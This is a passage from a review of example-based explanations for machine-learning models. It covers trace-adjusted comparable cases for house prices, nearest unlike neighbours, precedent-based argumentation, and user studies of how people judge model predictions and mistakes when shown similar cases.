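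These are worst-case results, so they don't show that every audit of this kind fails. They also don't apply to an auditor who can submit inputs, because she can place as many as she likes inside a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and that users who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the explanations are true. An explanation that passes could still mislead in some other way, so they treat a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

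### Adjusting a distant case to the query

Property valuers rarely find two houses that are exactly alike, so they start from the sale price of a similar house and add or subtract an amount for each difference. In case-based reasoning this is the revision step, which case-based explanations usually leave out. Zhang and colleagues include it, but take the size of each adjustment from the model instead of the property market.

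A simple way to do this is to fit a line to the model around the stored case, as LIME does, and extend it to the query. If the query is far away, the model may have departed from the line long before it gets there. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a path made of several straight pieces, which they call a trace. The path starts at the stored case's features χ₀, passes through hypothetical cases χ₁, χ₂ and so on, and ends at the query's features. On piece τ the estimated price is

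ỹ(x) = w_τ · x + b_τ

where w_τ holds the slopes for that piece, and the constants b_τ make the pieces join up. An optimiser chooses the slopes and the hypothetical cases to minimise a weighted sum of five losses. In the table, Δ is the change from one step to the next:

| Loss | Formula | What it discourages | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | absolute value of f(x) − ỹ(x) | prices that differ from the model's | 1 |
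| Sparsity | Σ ‖χ_τ − χ_τ₋₁‖₁ | large total changes in the features | 10 |
| Disjointness | most times that any one feature changes | returning to the same feature | 10 |
| Monotonicity | Σ [max(0, −Δχ_τ·Δχ_τ₋₁) + max(0, −Δỹ_τ·Δỹ_τ₋₁)] | features or prices that reverse direction | 1 |
| Evenness | Σ (Δỹ_τ − average Δỹ)² | price steps of very different sizes | 1 |

Only the faithfulness loss compares the path with the model. The other four losses are there to make the path easier to read, and giving any of them more weight made the path less faithful on the house-price data. The sparsity loss is meant to limit how many features change at each step, but as written it has the same value for every path on which no feature reverses direction, so it doesn't by itself favour changing one feature at a time.

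One of their examples is a house with 910 square feet of living area. A similar house sold for $600,000, and the path adjusts it in three steps:

| Step | Change in price | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sale price | – | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to the city centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

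(The last two prices look $100 too low because the published figures are rounded.) The price falls and then rises, and the steps are very uneven, so the monotonicity and evenness losses allow exceptions. The last step adds $44,800 for being about 80 metres closer to the centre. A valuer would find that hard to defend, even if the model does behave that way.

### Why the adjusted price differs from the model's

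A second house sold for $710,000, and its adjusted price is $662,300. Weighting the two houses by similarity, 46% and 54%, gives an estimate of $620,200. The model predicts only $504,600.

Part of the gap would remain even if the paths followed the model perfectly. The adjustments from a case x to the query q would then add up to f(q) − f(x). But they start from the recorded price y, so the adjusted price would be

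y + f(q) − f(x) = f(q) + (y − f(x))

This is the model's prediction for the query plus the model's error on the stored case. The model predicted prices of $554,400 and $630,000 for the two stored houses, which are $45,600 and $80,000 below their sale prices. The weighted average of these errors is about $64,000.

The other $51,000 or so of the gap arises because the paths do not match the model closely. Applying the same adjustments to the model's prices for the two houses gives an estimate of about $556,000, which is still too high. From the first house to the query, the model's price falls by $49,800, but the path's price falls by only $29,300. From the second house to the query, the model's price falls by $125,400 and the path's by only $47,700.

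A buyer may sensibly start from recorded prices, because if the model underpriced two similar houses, it may well have underpriced this one too. Someone who wants to understand the model should start from the model's prices instead. The choice matters even more for yes-or-no decisions, to which Zhang and colleagues suggest extending the method by adjusting probabilities. The model gave borrower A a default probability of 0.58, but A repaid, so the recorded outcome counts as 0. The model gives the applicant 0.80. Adding the exact difference between the model's two probabilities to A's recorded outcome gives 0 + 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22, which implies repayment even though the model predicts default.

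### How faithfulness changed with distance

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the model's prediction using one to eight stored cases: a similarity-weighted average, a linear regression fitted to the cases, linear adjustments and traces. The five data sets covered house prices, software developers' salaries, energy use in buildings, drug sensitivity and crop yields. They measured unfaithfulness as the absolute difference between the estimate and the model's prediction.

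On house prices, traces were the most faithful at every distance and with any number of cases, followed by linear adjustments. The regression did about as badly as the plain average. All four methods became more faithful with more cases and less faithful as the average distance to the cases grew. The pattern was the same for salaries and crop yields. On the energy data, distance made the other three methods less faithful but barely affected traces. On the drug data, distance had little effect, probably because all the retrieved cases were close.

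Adjustment therefore makes distant cases more useful, but it usually doesn't make them as good as close ones. Traces also have an advantage partly by construction, because the optimiser fits each path to the model's predictions along a route that ends at the query, whereas the linear adjustments use a line fitted around the stored case. If the estimates in the study started from recorded values, as they do in the house example, some of the unfaithfulness came from the model's error on the stored cases. That error tends to average out over several cases, which might explain some of the benefit of using more of them.

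Even if a trace ends at the right price, its steps may be wrong. If two features interact, the amount credited to each depends on which one changes first. SHAP averages over all orders, but a trace follows only one. The hypothetical houses in between may also have combinations of features that no real house has, and the model's prices for them may be unreliable.

### The nearest case with a different decision

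Adjusting distant cases does not help an applicant whose neighbours all get the same decision as she does. Some systems deliberately return only such neighbours. Poché and colleagues consider it a major problem when a supposedly similar case has a different prediction from the query, because it confuses the user. A system can avoid this confusion by searching only among cases with the same predicted decision as the query.

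To show where the decision changes, the system can also show the nearest unlike neighbour, which LEAFAGE uses to decide where to fit its linear model. For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 20, this is borrower B, at a distance of 10. The decision must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so the boundary is at most 10 thousand away. It is also at least 3 thousand away, because the margin condition guaranteed the same decision within that distance. The boundary is in fact 4 thousand away, at a debt of 16. An analyst who can query the model could narrow this range by testing points along the line to B.

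Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the closest input with the opposite decision as a claim that every input nearer to the query gets the query's decision. This claim is true if the search covers all possible inputs, but a case base contains only a few of them, so B does not justify it. Someone who earns 40 and owes 15 would be only 5 away from the applicant, closer than B, and the model would predict repayment.

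The search also has to use the model's outputs. If it used recorded outcomes, it would return A, who is on the same side of the model's boundary as the applicant.

Poché and colleagues trace today's counterfactual explanations back to nearest unlike neighbours. A counterfactual shows how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. Ideally, it is realistic and differs from the query in few features. A stored case is realistic because it really happened, but it may differ in many features. B earns 6 thousand more than the applicant and owes 8 thousand less, so comparing the two doesn't show that only the debt matters. An artificial applicant who differs only in debt would show this, but she might not be realistic. The problem is worse when there are many features, because the nearest unlike neighbour may differ in almost all of them and be nearly as far away as any other case.

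A nearest unlike neighbour chosen by model output still gives some information about the model, because the decision must change somewhere between the query and that neighbour. It is probably less useful for persuading an applicant that a refusal was right, since it shows her someone similar whom the same model would approve.

### Cases between the query and the boundary

A case with the same decision can also be informative if it is closer to the boundary than the query is. In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) give the example of a friend in a bar who wants to convince you that you are too drunk to drive. Someone of your sex and weight who had eaten as little as you, had drunk less, and was still over the limit is a more convincing example than someone who had drunk more. Cunningham and Nugent likewise concluded that simply showing the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and that systems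 should choose cases based on how useful they are in an explanation.

An earlier method, explanation-oriented retrieval, relied on experts to define which cases would be useful. They had to draw a curve for each feature in each class, so five features and two classes required ten curves. Each curve showed how useful a case would be if it was higher or lower than the query on that feature. If the query was a driver over the limit, someone who had drunk slightly less would score highly and someone who had drunk more would score low. Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred this method's case to the nearest neighbour for eight out of nine queries. For the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

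Cummins and Bridge wanted to find such cases without the curves. They first find the nearest case of the other class, leaving out any that seem to lie on the query's own side of the boundary. They then choose a case of the query's class in one of three ways:

- Sim-Miss takes the one closest to that opposite case.
- Global-Sim does the same, but only considers cases that are closer to the query than the opposite case is.
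- Attr-Sim prefers cases with as many features as possible between those of the query and the opposite case.

In the loan example, when the classes come from the model, the opposite case is B and all three methods choose A. Borrower A earned 44 and owed 17, which puts A between the applicant (40 and 20) and B (46 and 12) on both measures. A and B are the same two borrowers who helped the loan officer guess the model's other decisions.

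Cummins and Bridge, however, used recorded classes, which give a different result. A repaid, so A is now the opposite case, and the methods return C or D. Neither owed less than the applicant, so neither makes the refusal more convincing, and the officer learns nothing new about the boundary.

They tested the methods on 127 people whose breath they had data for from an evening in Dublin pubs in 2005. In 4,200 trials, Sim-Miss found no suitable case 20% of the time, Attr-Sim 24% and Global-Sim 41%, and the system then fell back on the nearest case of the same class. Explanation-oriented retrieval did so only 5% of the time. Thirty staff and students then compared pairs of cases and said which better convinced them that a prediction was right. Each method appeared in 90 comparisons:

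| Method | Preferred | Not preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-oriented retrieval | 14 | 70 | 6 |
| Sim-Miss | 61 | 24 | 5 |
| Global-Sim | 36 | 47 | 7 |
| Attr-Sim | 57 | 27 | 6 |

The methods without expert curves clearly did better than the one with them, though Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that their curves may have been poor. The test left out the fallback cases, so it doesn't show whether people preferred these cases to the nearest neighbour. It also used only correct predictions, so it could not show whether a case that makes a correct prediction more convincing would also do so for a wrong one.

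Cummins and Bridge say that their aim is justification, and that their cases are not the ones that produced the prediction. They also warn that mislabelled cases tend to be found near the boundary. A method that looks for the most borderline case of a class may therefore select one whose label is wrong.

### Precedents with a weaker case for the same result

Lawyers often argue that if a court decided a weaker case in someone's favour, it should decide a stronger one the same way. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma apply this reasoning to machine-learning predictions. Using their method requires knowing which outcome each feature favours. In the loan example, more debt favours default and more income favours repayment. A past default is a perfect precedent for predicting default if that borrower owed no more than the applicant and earned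 no less.

None of the five borrowers is a perfect precedent. C and D defaulted, but both earned less than the applicant, and C also owed more. The method then sets out an argument. One side cites D, who has the fewest relevant differences from the applicant. The other side objects that the applicant earns 15 thousand more than D. The first side could reply with a feature that makes the applicant more likely to default than D was, but there is none, because their debts are equal. It can only assert that the difference in income doesn't matter. This at least shows the officer what she has to assume to accept D as a precedent.

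In large case bases, the argument seldom gets that far. Prakken and Ratsma tested records of telecom customers who stayed or left, edible and poisonous mushrooms, and university applicants. They found a perfect precedent for the true outcome of more than 90% of cases in each full data set. They then looked for precedents for the predictions of a logistic regression on the telecom data and a random forest on the admissions data:

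| Data | Correct predictions with a perfect precedent | Wrong predictions with a perfect precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom, 500 customers | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Telecom, all 7,032 customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| University admissions, 500 applicants | 95.1% | 68.8% |

On the full telecom data, a perfect precedent is almost as easy to find for a wrong prediction as for a correct one, so finding one is weak evidence that the prediction is right. For about half of these customers, the records contain a perfect precedent for the opposite of what happened. Customers have an average of 77 equally good precedents each, so a company could pick whichever sounded most persuasive.

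Prakken and Ratsma accept that such an explanation can differ completely from how the model works, since it shows only how another, more understandable method could justify the same prediction. The same reasoning would reveal something about the model if the precedents carried model outputs instead of recorded outcomes and the direction of each feature came from the model. Prakken and Ratsma took the directions from correlations in the data, which can differ from the directions the model uses.

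Suppose the bank knows that more debt never lowers its model's predicted probability of default and that more income never raises it. The model predicts default for borrower A, who earned 44 and owed 17. It must also predict default for everyone who earns 44 or less and owes 17 or more, however far they are from A, and this includes the applicant. In a logistic regression, each feature always moves the prediction in the same direction, so one stored case always determines the decision for a whole region. A neural network generally doesn't guarantee this unless its designers build the fixed directions in.

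## What do people learn about a model from its neighbours?

One stored case can sometimes determine a model's output for a whole region of inputs, but this helps a loan officer only if she draws the right conclusion from the case. Researchers test what people conclude by asking them to predict the model's output for another input, measuring whether they make better decisions of their own, or asking how convincing and trustworthy an explanation seems.

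Only the prediction test provides direct evidence about local faithfulness. If a loan officer sees a few borrowers and can then predict what the model would decide for the next applicant, the officer has learned something true about the model. Officers could make better lending decisions by learning from the recorded outcomes alone, and people can trust an explanation that has no connection with the model.

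User studies are scarce. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson note in *Cases are King* that Keane and Kenny's survey of twin systems found only a handful of papers with user tests. Most tests since then have measured ratings or decisions.

### Predicting the model's answer

The LEAFAGE user study is the exception. Adhikari and colleagues asked people to imagine they were buying a house and had an application that predicted whether its value was low (under $150,000) or high (over $200,000). The model was a support vector machine trained on houses sold in Ames, Iowa, described by living area, year built, quality, and numbers of bathrooms and bedrooms. Participants saw a house, the prediction and one of four explanations. They then saw a second, similar house and had to say what the model would predict for it or answer "I do not know".

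Of 114 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 86 passed the attention checks. Each judged ten houses per type of explanation, which gives 860 answers per row. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well they understood the reasons for each prediction:

| Explanation | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 722 | 89 | 49 | 3.66 |
| Chart of feature importance | 620 | 173 | 67 | 3.92 |
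| Similar houses | 759 | 88 | 13 | 4.07 |
| Both | 736 | 101 | 23 | 4.13 |

People felt that they understood the model better with any explanation than with none, but the chart made their predictions significantly worse. They predicted better with similar houses than with no explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If "I do not know" counts as a failure, similar houses closed about 27% of the gap between unaided and perfect prediction. That is within the range Mayne and colleagues found when language models read the explanations.

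The gain comes from fewer "I do not know" answers. The number of wrong answers barely changed, from 89 to 88, and among people who gave a definite answer, 89% were right without an explanation and 90% with similar houses. The examples may have given unsure participants real information, or just enough confidence to make a guess that was likely to be right anyway.

Adhikari suspects that the test was too easy. The study left out houses worth between $150,000 and $200,000, where the answer is hardest to guess, and 86% of the participants had looked into buying a house before. Some participants complained that the chart did not show the value at which a feature would change the prediction. A table of similar houses from both classes gives a rough idea of that value.

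Differences between the houses could also explain these results. Everyone saw the same 40 explanations, ten of each type, for 40 houses drawn at random, so each type seems to have had its own ten houses. Each house accounts for 86 answers. The chart finished 102 answers behind no explanation, a gap that two unusually difficult houses could produce, and similar houses led by only 37. It is plausible that giving no explanation can be better than giving some kinds of explanation, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. A better design would rotate the houses among the four conditions.

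The study also measured persuasion by whether participants accepted each prediction. They accepted 87% of predictions without an explanation and 90% when shown similar houses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the model was very accurate on the houses in the study, the result is weak evidence of how people treat its mistakes.

### Convincing explanations

The earliest study of this kind, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003), measured only how convincing people found a prediction. The predictions were about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal limit for driving. Participants saw them with the case of a similar earlier drinker, with a rule, or with no explanation. According to Gates and colleagues, participants found cases decisively more convincing than rules. Nugent and Cunningham cited the result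 two years after the study but said it holds "in some domains".

That qualification is sensible, because most adults have some idea of how drink, food and body size affect a person and can judge whether an earlier drinker is a fair comparison. A later study by Doyle and colleagues, which Gates and colleagues also describe, added two domains, hospital decisions about bronchiolitis and an online clinic. Cases helped in all three. Bronchiolitis was the only domain where people preferred cases chosen to lie closer to the decision boundary. The researchers suggested that the direction of each feature's effect was harder to see there.

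Gates and colleagues returned to the pub data with 89 participants, nearly all with a background in science or technology. Each person worked through the same 12 drinkers and saw the nearest case in one of four formats: alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with that comparison in words, or next to the nearest case with the opposite outcome. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation informed them about the system's decision, how convincing it was, and how much they would trust the system's future decisions.

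Adding the opposite case lowered all three ratings. In an analysis that controlled for wrong predictions and how similar the cases were, the nearest case alone scored higher than the pair by about 0.25 for good information, 0.30 for convincingness and 0.26 for trust. The tables and the text did not score significantly higher than the plain case.

Gates and colleagues call the opposite case detrimental, but about half of the system's predictions were wrong, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers, and nobody told the participants. Their average trust was still on the positive side of the scale in every format, so a display that lowered trust brought it closer to what the system's accuracy justified. An opposite case also narrows down where the decision changes, which should help someone predict the system's next answer. People could therefore rate one display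 higher but predict the system better with the other, and this study collected only ratings.

The study also suggests that ratings are poor evidence of faithfulness. The system was a case-based reasoner, so the nearest case was the reason for each prediction. Participants could not tell this from the display, and they would presumably have given similar ratings if a neural network had made the same predictions and someone had added the cases afterwards.

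Professional users have given good ratings too. Four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, tested a display by Weerts and colleagues and gave it an average of 5.64 for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use on a seven-point scale. The ratings cover the whole dashboard, which showed the model's confidence and a chart of SHAP contributions as well as the similar transactions. The test shows only that the analysts liked the tool, because it had four participants, no comparison display and no measure of how many alerts they judged correctly. An earlier study by the same researchers suggested that SHAP explanations alone did not improve decisions on alerts.

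The analysts said the display matched their intuitions about when to trust a fraud rule. Weerts and colleagues expect it to help most with cases where an analyst has no intuition yet, but those are also the cases where a person is least able to judge whether two transactions are really alike.

### Estimating prices and salaries

The most detailed recent evidence is about decisions. Zhang and colleagues first watched 25 university students (average age 23) think aloud as they estimated house prices, salaries and energy use. Each student tried two or three of four displays: stored cases alone, cases with a linear regression, cases with linear adjustments, and cases with step-by-step adjustments called traces.

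When shown only stored cases, people often relied on the closest one or two and ignored the rest. The regression appealed mainly to participants with technical backgrounds. Two real-estate students recognised the adjustments from their field, but others wanted to know where the amounts came from. Several found the traces overwhelming. One participant opened the detailed steps for the first few cases, became convinced, and later felt too lazy to look at them. Another only checked that each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then followed the final price.

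In the main experiment, 330 people recruited online each used one of the four displays, with one to four stored cases at a time, for either houses or salaries. They practised on four examples with feedback, then gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. Zhang and colleagues took the middle of the range as the person's estimate.

A narrow range is good only if it is in the right place, so one of the measures combines the two. It treats the answer as a bell curve with midpoint m, 90% of which lies inside the stated range, and takes the height of the curve at the true value y:

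p(y) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − m)²/(2σ²)), where σ = (width of the range)/3.29

Suppose a house sold for $620,000 and three people give ranges centred on $600,000. The person who answers $570,000 to $630,000 scores about twice as much as the person who answers $500,000 to $700,000. The third person, who answers $590,000 to $610,000, is overconfident and scores about a twentieth as much as the person with the widest range.

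People who used traces had smaller errors, narrower ranges and higher combined scores than people who used the other displays. Neither the regression nor the linear adjustments improved on unadjusted cases. Adding a second case improved results on every measure, but adding a fourth increased the error. The simulated analyst of Weerts and colleagues needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model on some data. People reading a table of features apparently struggle with four cases, although a program can easily average the outcomes of 20.

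People rated the displays almost equally helpful and easy to use, even though they did better with one of them. In the LEAFAGE study, by contrast, people felt they had learned more than their predictions showed. How helpful people find an explanation is evidently a poor guide to how much it helps them.

The experiment does not show that participants understood the model better. They estimated the true price or salary, not the model's output for a new house. The display also included an estimate calculated from the cases, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that estimates from traces were the most accurate. A participant who copied that estimate would have done better with traces without learning how the model estimates house prices. Every participant also saw stored cases, so the results compare ways of adjusting cases and cannot show whether having cases is better than having none.

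Interviews with five real-estate professionals revealed a different risk, that valuers may treat a model's own estimates as independent support for its valuation. One interviewee who often struggles to find comparable properties liked the hypothetical houses along each trace because they could serve as additional references. Another objected that those houses have no market prices and are not reliable. The objection is right, since the prices of hypothetical houses come from the model.

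### Mistakes that look reasonable

A neighbour can make a wrong decision seem more acceptable than it is. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, 2021) tested this in three studies with a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Participants judged right and wrong classifications, with or without seeing the nearest training images found by a twin system. The share of wrong classifications varied from 3% to 60%.

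*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes two experiments of this kind, with 349 participants in all. In both, people who saw neighbours rated the network's mistakes as more correct than people who saw none did. Neighbours had no such effect on ratings of correct classifications. The 2021 article apparently includes both experiments, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

People still recognised the mistakes as mistakes. Once more than about 4% of the classifications were wrong, people trusted the network less and found it less reasonable, even when they were shown neighbours.

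The shift in ratings could mean two things. Someone who sees that a badly written 6 resembles several training images labelled 0 may correctly conclude that the network made an understandable error. Someone else may be misled into thinking that the digit could be a 0 after all. Ratings of correctness cannot distinguish these two reactions, but researchers could do so by asking participants which other digits the network would misread.

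Everyone in those experiments could read the digits for themselves. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, gave 96 English speakers the same kind of task with familiar digits and with the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. Before each set, participants saw an average image of every numeral with its label. They then judged 21 classifications, nine of them wrong, each with three neighbours:

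| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications caught | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, correct classifications | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, wrong classifications | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages seem to leave out neutral answers, since the 96 participants judged 1,152 correct classifications in each set but the published totals are 1,144 and 1,097. If neutral answers were also left out for the wrong classifications, most of the non-neutral judgements about misread Kannada numerals accepted the wrong label. Participants still rated the neighbours shown with those mistakes as no less helpful than the ones shown with misread familiar digits, and they spent roughly 15 seconds on each kind.

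To use a neighbour well, a person has to know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. Readers of Kannada know which loops and strokes matter, but to everyone else, three similar shapes with the same label look like confirmation that the model is right. A junior loan officer could likewise be reassured by three borrowers who resemble the applicant in every way she knows how to check.

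Every participant in Ford and Keane's study saw neighbours, so the study measures the effect of familiarity, not of the neighbours. People unfamiliar with Kannada might have missed just as many errors without any examples. Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not help these participants, and the low scores support that, but the study cannot show whether the neighbours made the task harder.

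### When neighbours expose a mistake

How much a matching neighbour should raise someone's confidence depends on how often neighbours also match when the model is wrong:

odds that the model is right, after a match = odds before × Pr(match, given that the model is right) / Pr(match, given that it is wrong)

Suppose the bank's model is right for 90% of applicants, so the odds that a prediction is correct are 9 to 1, and the vote of the neighbours' recorded outcomes matches 95% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. A match then raises the odds to 9 × 0.95/0.50, or about 17 to 1, a probability of 94%. A mismatch lowers them to 9 × 0.05/0.50, or 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. The officer therefore has good reason to look again at any applicant for whom the vote differs from the model's prediction.

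If the system shows only neighbours with the predicted outcome, both percentages are 100 and the probability stays at 90%. An officer who becomes more confident after seeing such neighbours is over-relying on them. Prakken and Ratsma's perfect precedents are nearly as uninformative. On their full telecom data, the percentages were 96.9 and 93.5, which would raise the probability only from 90% to 90.3%. COLE also favours neighbours with the predicted label, so twin systems that use it will seldom show the disagreeing neighbours that would warn a user.

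Neighbours that warn of a mistake are a poor guide to what the model does at that query. But a display that labels each case with both the model's output and the recorded outcome can show the user what the model does near the query and how often it is right there.

Some evidence suggests that people do use this information. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which examples the model had predicted wrongly prompted people to compare them with the query, and they then overrode both the model's prediction and their own first intuition. Doyle and colleagues found that nearest unlike neighbours had little effect overall but were useful when participants thought a recommendation was wrong.

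Zhang and colleagues showed their 25 students both the true value and the model's prediction for each stored case. One participant noticed that the model's predictions were too low for all the stored cases, and raised their own estimate for the new case above the model's prediction. An adjusted case makes the same correction when it starts from the recorded price. This strategy worked only when the errors were in the same direction. Another participant, who saw a mixture of predictions that were too high and too low, found it hard to infer anything from them.
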